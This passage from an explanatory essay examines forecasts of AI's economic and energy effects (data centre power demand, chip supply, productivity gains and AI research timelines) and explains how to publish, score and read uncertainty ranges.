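It chose cautious inputs in the first two steps and believed the fourth was generous too. But the 10.7% average growth in chip production comes from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry. AI chips are a small part of that industry, so their production can grow much faster. Epoch AI's 2024 study of training limits assumed growth of 30 to 100% a year. At 30%, compounded over seven years, the US would need only 42% of world production, less than its present share (own arithmetic), so the mismatch depends on the growth rate chosen.

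Connection requests are better evidence that developers ask for too much. AEP Ohio's queue of data centres fell from 30 GW to 13 GW when the utility tightened its requirements in 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Australia's grid operator received 44 GW of requests, but Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre 'Phantom Demand'* (2025) estimates that six-sevenths of this is phantom, which leaves about 6 GW. Astrid Atkinson, who runs a grid software company, thinks utilities see five to ten times as many requests as there will be data centres, CIO Dive reports. The share of requests that becomes real demand could therefore be from 10 to 43% (own arithmetic). Even 43% is probably too high, since some projects left in Ohio's queue will fail.

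### Wrong in both directions

Forecasters used to overestimate data centres' electricity use. It rose 90% between 2000 and 2005 and 24% between 2005 and 2009, according to the World Resources Institute, so anyone who extended the first trend to 2009 would have been 35% too high (own arithmetic). Worldwide use then stayed roughly flat from 2010 to 2018, although demand for computing soared, because the energy needed per unit of computing fell about as fast. Forecasters who predicted power shortages had misjudged this gain in efficiency.

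Power companies had made a more expensive mistake of this kind before. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for 20 years, and forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that growth would continue. The Washington Public Power Supply System started building five nuclear plants and finished one. In 1983 it said it couldn't pay $2.25 billion of its bonds, then the largest public bond failure in US history, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

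Koomey's *New report out today* (2026) warns that people have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades. That is a fair reading of the past, but some recent forecasts have been too low. Data center capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than BloombergNEF had forecast, and 20% higher in Texas. In July 2026, BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52%, seven months after its previous forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that the 2035 figure rose from roughly 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December and 194 GW the next July.

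Revisions to a good forecast shouldn't go in a predictable direction, because a forecaster who expects to raise a figure next year should raise it now. Two large increases in a row don't prove there is a problem, but they suggest that the analysts reacted too slowly, probably because of their method. The latest increase came mainly from another 101 GW of projects that developers had announced since December. A forecast that counts announced projects will miss those not yet announced, so it will tend to be too low while the industry expands. It may also be too high when the industry contracts, because developers are slow to cancel.

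The same forecast may now err in the opposite direction. Companies that have never built a data centre are behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects, which total 87 GW. Because the errors are this large in both directions, the record supports widening a range on both sides more than it supports lowering its centre.

### Did the first range hold?

A simple test of a forecast is whether later revisions fall inside the range first published, but many forecasters publish only a single number, as BloombergNEF does in its public figures. A range around its April 2025 figure for 2035 would have had to extend up to 2.5 times that figure to include the latest one. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) noted in December that even 106 GW was conservative compared with estimates from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and others, so a reader who had collected several forecasts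 would have been less surprised by the revisions.

Forecasters can also use past revisions to judge how wide a range should be. The error in today's forecast is the sum of all the revisions still to come, so a forecaster whose 2035 figure has just moved by a factor of 1.8 in seven months should not publish a range for 2035 that is much narrower than that.

The Berkeley Lab researchers published a range for 2028, and their later figure falls within it. This is mildly encouraging, but the later figure is a revised forecast, not an outcome, and the researchers gave no probability for the range.

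The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes full probability distributions, which makes its misses easier to see. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates sharply earlier. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

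The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%, so it would have been outside a 90% interval.

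METR's figure is itself an estimate, with a wide range of 1.3- to 3-fold for the overall rate. At 1.3-fold, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold (own arithmetic), which would have been much less surprising. The new date is also less surprising than the speedup, because Kokotajlo had already given a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029. So the August forecast was probably wrong about the present state of AI research but left reasonable room for the date that followed from it.

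Acemoglu's forecast is harder to test. According to MIT News, he told *The Washington Post* that AI had accelerated at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026 and that agentic models were "certainly much better in terms of a number of tasks". Those remarks bear on one input to his forecast, the 20% exposure figure, which rests on ratings from 2023. They don't show that his TFP forecast is wrong, and he hasn't abandoned his general view. In April, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Acemoglu still expected widespread automation to take longer than the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI predict.

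The productivity statistics can't show which forecast is right either. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson 2026) reports that US labour productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to about 0.1 points a year of labour productivity growth, a seventh of the 0.7-point increase (own arithmetic). The faster growth began before the release of ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started it, but nobody can rule out that AI now accounts for a seventh of it, or half. Statistical agencies also revise the data after publication. Imas first wrote that AI's gains were not yet visible in national figures, then changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

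| Forecast | First published | Later figure | Inside the first range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data centre electricity in 2028, Berkeley Lab | 325–580 TWh | 464 TWh (revised forecast) | yes, but the range had no probability |
| US data centre capacity in 2035, BloombergNEF | 78 GW | 194 GW (revised forecast) | single figure only |
| Speedup of AI progress from AI, November 2026, AI Futures Project | under 4% chance of 1.7-fold or more | 1.7-fold (estimate) | no, for a 90% interval |
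| TFP gain over ten years, Acemoglu | 0.53–0.9% across his variations | outcome due in the 2030s | too early |

Forecasters can test an estimate sooner if they publish what they expect each factor to be in a year or two. Long before anyone could detect the effect on TFP, a survey could check the predicted share of exposed work for which firms find AI worthwhile.

### Scoring a set of ranges

The simplest score is *coverage*, the share of intervals that contained the true value, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. Coverage alone is easy to game, because a forecaster can score 90% by giving nine extremely wide intervals and one extremely narrow one.

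The *interval score* fixes this by charging for width as well as for misses. The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out its properties in 2007. For a 90% interval it is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the true value

The second term is zero if the range contains the true value, and lower scores are better. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% probability outside the range. Raising the top of the range by 1 GW always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the second term by up to 20 if the true value is above the top. Raising it therefore helps on average only while the forecaster sees more than a one in twenty chance that the true value is above the top. A forecaster gets the best expected score by putting the top at their own 95th percentile and, by the same reasoning, the bottom at their 5th.

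The forecast for 2025 was about 40.5 GW, and the true figure was 47 GW. Suppose one analyst had put a 90% range of 10% on either side of the forecast and another had used 25% (both invented). The first range, 36.5 to 44.6 GW, scores 8.1 for its width plus 20 × 2.43 for its miss, or about 57. The second, 30.4 to 50.6 GW, contains the true figure and scores about 20, its width alone. If capacity had come in at 41 GW, the first analyst would have had the better (lower) score, 8 against 20 (own arithmetic). Quantities that could be several times higher or lower are better scored on their logarithms, so that an error of a factor of two adds the same penalty at 5 GW as at 500 GW.

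Ten forecasts are too few to show whether a forecaster's ranges are well calibrated, and a single forecast shows even less. A forecaster whose 90% ranges are exactly right, and whose errors are independent, misses three or more times in ten about 7% of the time. Another whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time gets at least nine in ten right about 15% of the time. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error of the first forecaster's hit rate falls to 3 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two apart (own calculation).

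Forecasts of AI's impact rarely come in hundreds, and they are seldom independent. Nearly every US region ended 2025 with more data centre capacity than BloombergNEF had expected. Counting each region as a separate miss would exaggerate the evidence, because one underestimate of the boom caused most of them. The formula for the value of several correlated forecasts applies here too. If the correlation between one range containing the truth and another doing so is 0.5, ten ranges are worth only

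10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent ones. The AI Futures Project's surprise is also a single event. Somebody who assigns a 4% probability to each of 25 unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. It is a good reason to look for a fault in the model, as Lifland and colleagues are doing, but it doesn't measure how overconfident they usually are.

### What to print beside the number

A reader needs the median, the interval, the probability the interval is supposed to have and a list of what it leaves out. For Aghion and Bunel's formula with their ranges for exposure and the profitable share, and the wider 8 to 66% range for the labour saving, the result might read like this (own calculation):

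> The median estimate is that AI adds 0.26 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. The 90% interval is 0.05 to 0.86 if errors in the factors are independent, and 0.02 to 1.8 if they are perfectly correlated. The estimate excludes faster research and new products, which would raise it.

This takes three sentences and shows that the assumption about dependence matters more than most readers would guess. A table of the inputs and their distributions should follow.

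Exclusions affect even estimates of the present. S&P Global (2025) put the grid power supplied to US data centres at 61.8 GW by the end of 2025, while BloombergNEF counts about 47 GW of installed capacity. The first figure is about 31% higher, at least partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. Third-party forecasts for 2030 differ by about 100 GW, and nobody can tell how much of that is real disagreement until forecasters state what they count.

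Forecasters should also state whether a range is a set of probabilities or a set of scenarios. The World Resources Institute reports projections of US data centre electricity use in 2030 that run from 200 to over 1,050 TWh. This range shows what various organisations have published, and the probability that actual use will fall inside it is unknown. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends that power planners examine many futures instead of looking for a single most likely forecast. It suggests that a new power plant might be a safe bet if seven out of nine scenarios call for one. Scenarios are useful for finding decisions that work in every case, but the two in which the plant stands idle could be the most likely.

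Publishing the model lets readers replace an input they doubt. The MIT Stone Center has done this for productivity with an online tool that puts the inputs of Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and Korinek and colleagues side by side and lets users change them. It also explains its conversions. Korinek and colleagues report total gains over six years, so the tool takes the logarithm of the total and divides by six to get annual rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points for their three scenarios. A reader can check the most extreme one by multiplying its inputs:

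0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.144

This is close to the 13.4% from their full model. The tool's dials take single values, though, so moving them gives a new point estimate with no range. A spreadsheet that also contained the distributions and correlations would be more useful.

### Does a range cost trust?

Some forecasters leave ranges out because they fear readers will trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, either alone or with a numerical range or verbal warning of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning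 was verbal. This suggests that "0.05 to 0.86" reduces trust less than "there is considerable uncertainty", and it is more informative.

Giving uncertainty estimates can increase trust in a forecast that people have to act on. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants played a manager deciding whether to pay for salting icy roads. Those who saw uncertainty estimates with the overnight temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw the temperature alone.

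Neither study tested anything like a 2035 forecast whose highest value is 17 times its lowest. Trust might fall further with a range that wide, and perhaps it should, because readers are right to rely less on its median.

### Questions to ask of a published figure

- What is each share a share of? The 23% in Acemoglu's chain is a share of pay for visual tasks, but he applied it to all work exposed to AI.
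- Where is the headline in its own range? Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 is at about the 95th percentile of the results their ranges imply.
- Does a factor's range cover more than sampling error? METR's interval for its 2025 trial has a log standard deviation of 0.08, while four programming studies differ from one another by 0.41.
- How likely is the range to contain the truth? Smith and colleagues give 521 to 843 TWh for 2030 as a stress test, with no probability.
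- Could the errors move together? The top of the 90% interval for Aghion and Bunel's chain rises from 0.69 to 1.07 points a year if they do so perfectly.
- Would another reasonable formula change the answer? Anthropic's 1.8 points a year fell to 0.6 once it allowed for bottlenecks and failed attempts by business users.
- How solid is the cross-check? The 90% of world chip supply that London Economics International calculated becomes 42% if chip production grows by 30% a year.
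- What was the last forecast? BloombergNEF put US data centre capacity in 2035 at 78 GW in April 2025 and at 194 GW fifteen months later.
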